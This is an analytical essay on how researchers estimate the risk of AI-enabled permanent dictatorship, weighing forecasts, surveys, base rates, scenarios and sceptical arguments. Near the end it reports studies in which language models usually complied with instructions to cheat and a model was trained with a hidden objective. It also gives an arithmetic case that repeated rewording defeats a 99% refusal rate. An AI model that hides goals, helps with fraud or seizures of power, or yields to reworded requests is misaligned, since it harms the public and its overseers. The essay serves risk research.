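
Building such a regime requires a leader who wants to do it, as well as the means. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that some leaders would want to. They define malevolence as high levels of four traits that psychologists study together: psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and sadism. They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao showed such traits, and that people like them reach the top more often than chance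 would predict because they want power more and will do more to get it.

The risk could depend heavily on whether malevolent people are more likely than others to gain power, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one person in 100 is malevolent enough to want a totalitarian regime, and that 20 people will be in a position to build one over the coming decades. If malevolent people are as common among those 20 as in the general population, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 is malevolent. If they are five times as common, the chance is 64%.

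The historical evidence for Althaus and Baumann's claim that dictators had malevolent personalities is weaker than it sounds. No one formally assessed Stalin's personality, and people who already know about his crimes will find signs of cruelty in his youth. Tyranny also doesn't require a malevolent leader. A sincere believer in a perfect society might do as much harm, and so might a frightened ruler who expected his enemies to kill him if he lost power. These other motives make it more likely that someone would try to build such a regime, so that premise doesn't depend on Althaus and Baumann being right about personality.

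"Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors" proposes developing tests for malevolence that people can't cheat, which could help keep dangerous people out of powerful jobs. It also suggests that if parents come to select embryos by their genes, selecting against malevolent traits could help. These remedies carry risks of their own. A government could use such a test to declare its opponents mentally unfit, much as Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and locked them up.

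Requiring several people's approval would be safer, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for military AI. Amodei mainly fears that autonomous weapons will leave too few "fingers on the button". If 5% of leaders are malevolent and three independently chosen leaders must all agree, the chance that all three are malevolent is about one in 8,000. But a leader who picks the other two will pick people who obey him, so other branches of government would have to appoint them.

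## How researchers judge whether such a regime is plausible

There is no known case of a leader using AI to build a regime of this kind, so researchers can't estimate the risk by counting past cases. Some guess the probability of each step and multiply the guesses together, and some ask experts. Others look at how often similar things have happened, or write detailed scenarios of how it might happen. Very few have produced a numerical estimate, and those who have were estimating different things.

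### Multiplying the steps

80,000 Hours estimates the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses. The last two columns show the result of doubling or halving every guess.

| Step | Guess | All doubled | All halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future technology, especially AI, makes permanent rule possible | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Someone tries to use it for that | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
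| They gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed | 5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| **Overall risk** | **0.3%** | **2.5%** | **0.04%** |

The highest result is 64 times the lowest. 80,000 Hours says it is unsure of all three guesses and invites readers to try their own. It would be hard to show that the third guess should be 5% rather than 10% or 2.5%, so the calculation supports "probably below a few per cent" much better than it supports 0.3%.

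The steps also affect one another. Multiplying works only if each figure takes the earlier steps as given, and 80,000 Hours says that its 5% assumes that permanent rule is possible and that someone tries. But attempts would be more common in some futures than in others. Suppose that permanent rule is possible, and that AI is equally likely to make it fairly easy or only just feasible. If it is fairly easy, there is a 40% chance that someone tries and a 9% chance that an attempt works. If it is only just feasible, the chances are 10% and 1%. The averages are still 25% and 5%, but most attempts happen where success is easier, so an attempt has a 7.4% chance of working, and the overall risk rises from 0.31% to 0.46%. The effect could also go the other way, for example if easy methods alarmed other countries into resisting early.

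A single chain of steps leaves out other routes. 80,000 Hours describes four: one state comes to dominate the world, international institutions gradually become tyrannical, someone uses AI to bring down a democracy from within, or a government entrenches itself in one large country. Its calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which a government that wanted to keep only its own country might not need. If the four routes were independent, with chances of 0.3%, 0.5%, 1% and 3% (invented figures), the chance of at least one would be nearly 5%. Most of that would come from the last route, which the calculation hardly covers.

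Breaking an estimate into more steps doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, which concerns AI systems that seize power for themselves, prompted a similar argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter thought the report's conclusion was badly wrong and suspected the "Multiple Stages Fallacy", in which someone lists many steps, hesitates to call any of them nearly certain, and ends up with a very low overall probability. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, even if the same person would have put the whole event at 50%.

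Listing more routes to such a regime can lead researchers to overestimate its probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people gave "natural causes" of death a lower probability than the total they gave for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately. An analyst who gives each of ten routes a modest chance may arrive at too high a total in the same way.

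Some people in the effective altruism movement have proposed assessing each risk factor separately, asking how likely it is, how much it would raise the chance of lasting authoritarian rule, and how that rule would damage the long-term future. This would make disagreements easier to locate, but the answers would still be guesses.

### Caplan's 5%

The other figure that people often cite is Caplan's 5% for a world totalitarian government that emerges within a thousand years and lasts a thousand more. In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he also gave the figures he would adopt if he knew how certain things would turn out:

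| If Caplan knew that | His estimate |
|---|---|
| nothing more than he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it | 3% |
| the same technology arrives under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| the number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| the number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Control over genetic screening changes his estimate by a factor of about three, while the number of countries changes it by a factor of 250, so his overall 5% mostly reflects his judgement about world government. He can't have thought world government was more than about 20% likely, because he put the risk under one at 25%, and 25% of anything higher than 20% would exceed 5%.

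Caplan thought better surveillance was unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year had been enough to keep the Soviet Union in fear after Stalin. When Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest, Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that the first country to make the breakthrough could keep its monopoly long enough. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours described him as fairly sceptical that AI would lead to extreme, rapid change. Readers who disagree with him about AI therefore have little reason to adopt his estimate.

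An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile put the risk at 0.3%. Caplan's estimate was 5% over ten centuries, which is about 0.5% per century if spread evenly. The two figures are close partly by coincidence. Caplan expected world government to emerge gradually over a few centuries, so he would presumably put the risk for the next hundred years below 0.5%. He also counted only regimes that rule the whole world, while 80,000 Hours includes those that rule a large part of it. The 80,000 Hours estimate depends mainly on AI, which plays little part in Caplan's.

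Caplan defends putting a number on such risks because it shows which of two "serious" risks someone thinks is greater, and because they then have to change the number when evidence arrives. That is reasonable, but nobody alive will be able to check a forecast about the next thousand years. Philip Tetlock studied 284 experts and found that simple extrapolation usually beat their forecasts, even on political questions a few years ahead. Caplan himself wrote at Econlib that anyone whose own future seemed frightening after reading his chapter was taking him too seriously.

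### Asking AI researchers

Some researchers use surveys to gather many people's judgements instead of relying on one person's. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, for the research group AI Impacts. They asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for "authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations". The same share chose those levels for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and more did so for false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%).

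The result shows that the worry is common among people who know the technology, but it doesn't measure how likely they think such a regime is. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario might cause concern because it seems likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. A respondent could also have answered "extreme" because of what police already do in Xinjiang, without expecting any regime to last forever.

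AI Impacts published another round of its survey in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the round's most quoted figure comes from a question about extinction. In the 2023 wording, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, the question asks how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. This can't be used to update the 73%, because it is unclear whether a permanent human dictatorship, in which nearly everyone has lost power but the rulers are still human, would count as disempowerment of the species.

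The rise in the median also overstates how much opinion changed, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. Across three versions of the 2024 question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median barely reached 10%.

Wording matters a great deal in these surveys. Researchers in the 2024 round gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date moved to 2098 when researchers were asked instead when every occupation could be automated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk of attracting respondents who are optimistic about the field's potential. A survey about "stable totalitarianism"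 might get quite different answers from one about "a dictator who can't be removed".

Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 round and got about 2,050 replies, and its researchers think they probably heard from too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. At the Harvard event, a self-selected audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar extinction question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 specialists in AI risk. Of those who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe and 8% from Asia. Whether such a regime is plausible also depends heavily on soldiers, courts and party congresses, and specialists in AI aren't necessarily good judges of those.

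For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. The two concerns they raised most often were concentrated power and rapid AI progress in secret. The university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 online survey of 103 researchers, most of whom saw the main risks in how people might use AI. About 22% also thought that AGI already existed, so the respondents evidently did not all have the same technology in mind.

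Unlike ordinary surveys, forecasting tournaments reward accuracy. In one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI specialists gave a median 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, gave 2.13%. The two groups argued for months without coming close to agreement. Those questions counted deaths, so the forecasts may miss the risk of a secure dictatorship, which might not kill large numbers of people.

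Researchers may learn more by asking about nearer events that would make such a regime easier to build. 80,000 Hours reports that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. In a few years, researchers can compare that forecast with what happened. It covers only one such event, but forecasts of several would show whether the danger was growing.

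### Past frequencies

Another approach starts from how often something has happened before. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that measures democracy, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, and about 72% of the world's people lived in the autocracies. The 80,000 Hours profile uses slightly older V-Dem data, which counted 91 democracies. With so many autocracies, some will almost certainly have strong AI if it becomes widespread. As Sania and colleagues point out, AI can extend the reach of authoritarian practices but doesn't originate them, so countries that already use them are an obvious place to look first.

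These figures are less informative about totalitarian rule. V-Dem classed 56 of the 91 autocracies as electoral, which means they hold multiparty elections that aren't free or fair enough to count as democratic. Few of the other 35 try to control what their subjects believe. To estimate the frequency of totalitarian regimes, a researcher would have to decide which regimes to count, and by Arendt's strict definition there had been only two.

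Coups are easier to count. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne found 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010. Of these, 227 succeeded, or about 3.7 a year. If there were on average about 140 independent countries, the typical country had a 2.7% chance of a successful coup each year, or 24% over ten years. That figure is too high for a country like Canada, because coups have been concentrated in poor and unstable countries. An estimate based only on mature democracies, which almost never have coups, would be almost zero. The estimate therefore depends mainly on which countries researchers choose to compare, and the data don't determine that choice.

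Past coups show that a small force can be enough to seize power. 80,000 Hours cites 150 soldiers who overthrew Gabon's president, 60 who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. French troops restored Gabon's president within days, so that coup is equally evidence that outsiders can reverse a seizure of power.

A world totalitarian government has never existed, which makes its frequency harder to estimate. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for events that haven't happened yet. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next *m* years at

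*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Counting the years without a world totalitarian government from 1917, when the Bolsheviks took power, gives 109 years and a 48% chance of one in the next century. Counting from the first states, about 5,000 years ago, gives 2%. Neither estimate deserves much trust, because the first depends on the assumption that only modern conditions are relevant, and the second on the assumption that ancient Egypt is as informative as the twentieth century.

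Past frequencies are a good guide only while their causes stay the same. Coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers expect one another to obey the law. If armies replaced those soldiers with machines that obeyed one official, decades without a coup would be little evidence that one was still unlikely. Before August 1945, no single bomb had destroyed a city, so a forecast based on that record would have missed Hiroshima. AI might also lower the risk, for example by exposing plots early, so researchers can't simply raise the old frequency. The record is still a reasonable starting point for existing autocracies that merely buy better tools.

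### Detailed stories

Scenario writers try to show how the causes could change. The best-known scenario about advanced AI is *AI 2027*, which five researchers from the AI Futures Project published in early 2025. In one of its two endings, a small committee of officials and executives controls the most powerful AI. In 80,000 Hours' scenario of a ruling council, a company called Apex AI gains three of the nine seats and supplies the AI systems that advise the other members. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize control outright but don't need to, because their systems already steer every major decision. The coup scenarios of Davidson and his colleagues work similarly.

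A story like this can show one way such a regime could arise, provided each step is technically possible and each character has a believable reason to act. It also shows where people could intervene. In the Apex story, the company couldn't have steered the council so easily if council members had taken advice from several independently built systems.

Stories are a poor guide to how likely something is. Each added detail makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to come true, but often makes it more convincing. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave a chance about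 three times as high, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. People who find the Apex story persuasive may be making the same mistake. It is also a mistake to dismiss the story because a council with nine seats sounds unlikely, since the general danger doesn't depend on the number of seats.

Scenarios that give dates can at least be compared with events. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the *AI 2027* researchers judged that progress was about two-thirds as fast as they had described, and moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. They had revised this view by November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR, which tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused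 roughly 80% of the speed-up. If so, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate, the amount by which AI speeds up research is five months ahead of the scenario. They all expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

This forecast shifted by years within nine months, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The forecast also covers only technical progress. Faster research makes it more urgent to ask who will command the resulting systems, but it doesn't show that a committee or a president will use them to seize power.

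80,000 Hours worries that publicising how a small group could take over might inspire ambitious people to try it, or lead rivals to seize power because they expect others to. It thinks detailed descriptions of possible power grabs are easier to misuse than work on safeguards such as auditing AI systems.

### Would today's AI systems help?

One part of these scenarios, whether AI models would cooperate, can be tested now. A researcher could ask models to help plan an illegal seizure of power, draw up lists of dissidents or write orders for their arrest, and count how often they agree. Few published tests do this directly, though some related experiments are informative.

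In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Nils Köbis and colleagues compared how people and language models responded to instructions to cheat for someone else's financial benefit. When told to cheat as much as possible, most people refused to go that far, while the models usually complied. The most effective safeguard was a plain statement in the user's own instructions that cheating was forbidden, which someone plotting to seize power would be unlikely to include. Cheating over small sums is very different from shooting protesters, and developers train their models much harder against violence. But the experiment gives little support to the hope that AI will refuse bad orders as often as people do.

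*Democratic or Authoritarian?*, a 2025 study by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that models' answers generally favoured democratic values and leaders, but were more favourable to authoritarian leaders when the researchers asked in Mandarin. These answers may not predict what a model would do for a leader.

Some coup scenarios require a model that secretly serves another purpose, and researchers have also tested whether people can detect one. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. According to 80,000 Hours, the hidden objectives researchers have created so far are very basic and easy to detect, but it adds that real auditors might not get enough access.

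A high refusal rate on a compliance test can overstate how well a model resists misuse. If a model refuses 99% of requests to help with a coup and each attempt is independent, someone who rewords the request 300 times has a 95% chance of getting help at least once. One answer might be enough for a plan, but a robot army would have to obey reliably for weeks, so a 99% refusal rate would protect much better against the army. A government could also retrain the model. The tests measure how much help a plotter could get from a commercial product, so they are most relevant to people who don't control a developer or a state.

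### Why 80,000 Hours raised its ranking

80,000 Hours places stable totalitarianism in its "sometimes recommended" category because it thinks the outcome is less likely than several other catastrophes. In a later profile, it places "extreme power concentration" in its highest category, among the most pressing problems in the world. It gives no overall probability in that profile and says only that the chance is high enough to be very concerning.

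80,000 Hours gives several reasons for the ranking. It thinks some of the forces behind the risk are decently likely, such as AI replacing workers and AI research speeding itself up until one developer is far ahead. It already considers AI systems seizing power its top problem, and thinks the same conditions could help the people who control those systems seize power. Those in charge would probably use AI to entrench themselves, so the harm could last a very long time. 80,000 Hours also knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem, and in September 2025 the only public grant round it knew of was worth $4 million.

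80,000 Hours' ranking of extreme power concentration doesn't show that it now puts the chance of stable totalitarianism above 0.3%. Extreme power concentration includes outcomes that are neither totalitarian nor cruel, such as a benevolent dictator who lets everyone live in comfort. The ranking also depends on how neglected a problem is and whether anything can be done about it. 80,000 Hours is optimistic that something can be done, because nearly everyone would lose from such an outcome, including most people who are powerful today. It still advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly, since badly executed plans could make matters worse.

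### The sceptics' case

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known general argument against expecting sudden upheaval. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, and over decades. A laboratory can produce a better model in months, but companies then have to build products from it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, because of regulation and the need for testing.

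They also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI system could be much better than people at many tasks and still have no authority to do anything unless people connected it to weapons, bank accounts or government offices. If this is right, no company or government could suddenly gain an unbeatable lead, and rivals, courts and voters would have years to respond to each step.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against scenarios in which one laboratory's breakthrough leads to world domination within a year or two. Newer forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, the *AI 2027* researchers, don't refute it, because they concern the speed of research inside AI companies, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly doubt the speed of everything that comes afterwards. But governments sometimes adopt technology faster than factories do. Police in Xinjiang had a region-wide platform running within a few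 years, without waiting for it to be accurate. An army that fears losing a war may also skip tests that a hospital would require.

Narayanan and Kapoor share part of the concern. They list mass surveillance, concentrated power and support for authoritarian rule among the risks that matter more if AI is a normal technology. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, partly because that would concentrate power in those organisations. They dispute the idea of a sudden and permanent takeover, for which the numerical estimates are also weakest.

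80,000 Hours lists further reasons why power might stay spread out. There might be a low limit to how good AI can get at persuasion or research, and a speed-up in AI research might stall and let those behind catch up. People who hold power today, including voters and the press in democracies, would fight to keep it if they could see what was happening. According to 80,000 Hours, a country that was to outgrow the rest of the world combined would also have to start with more than half of the world's output, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. No country now has much more than a quarter of world output.

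These objections are stronger against a world regime than against permanent rule in one country, which slow adoption would delay but might not prevent.
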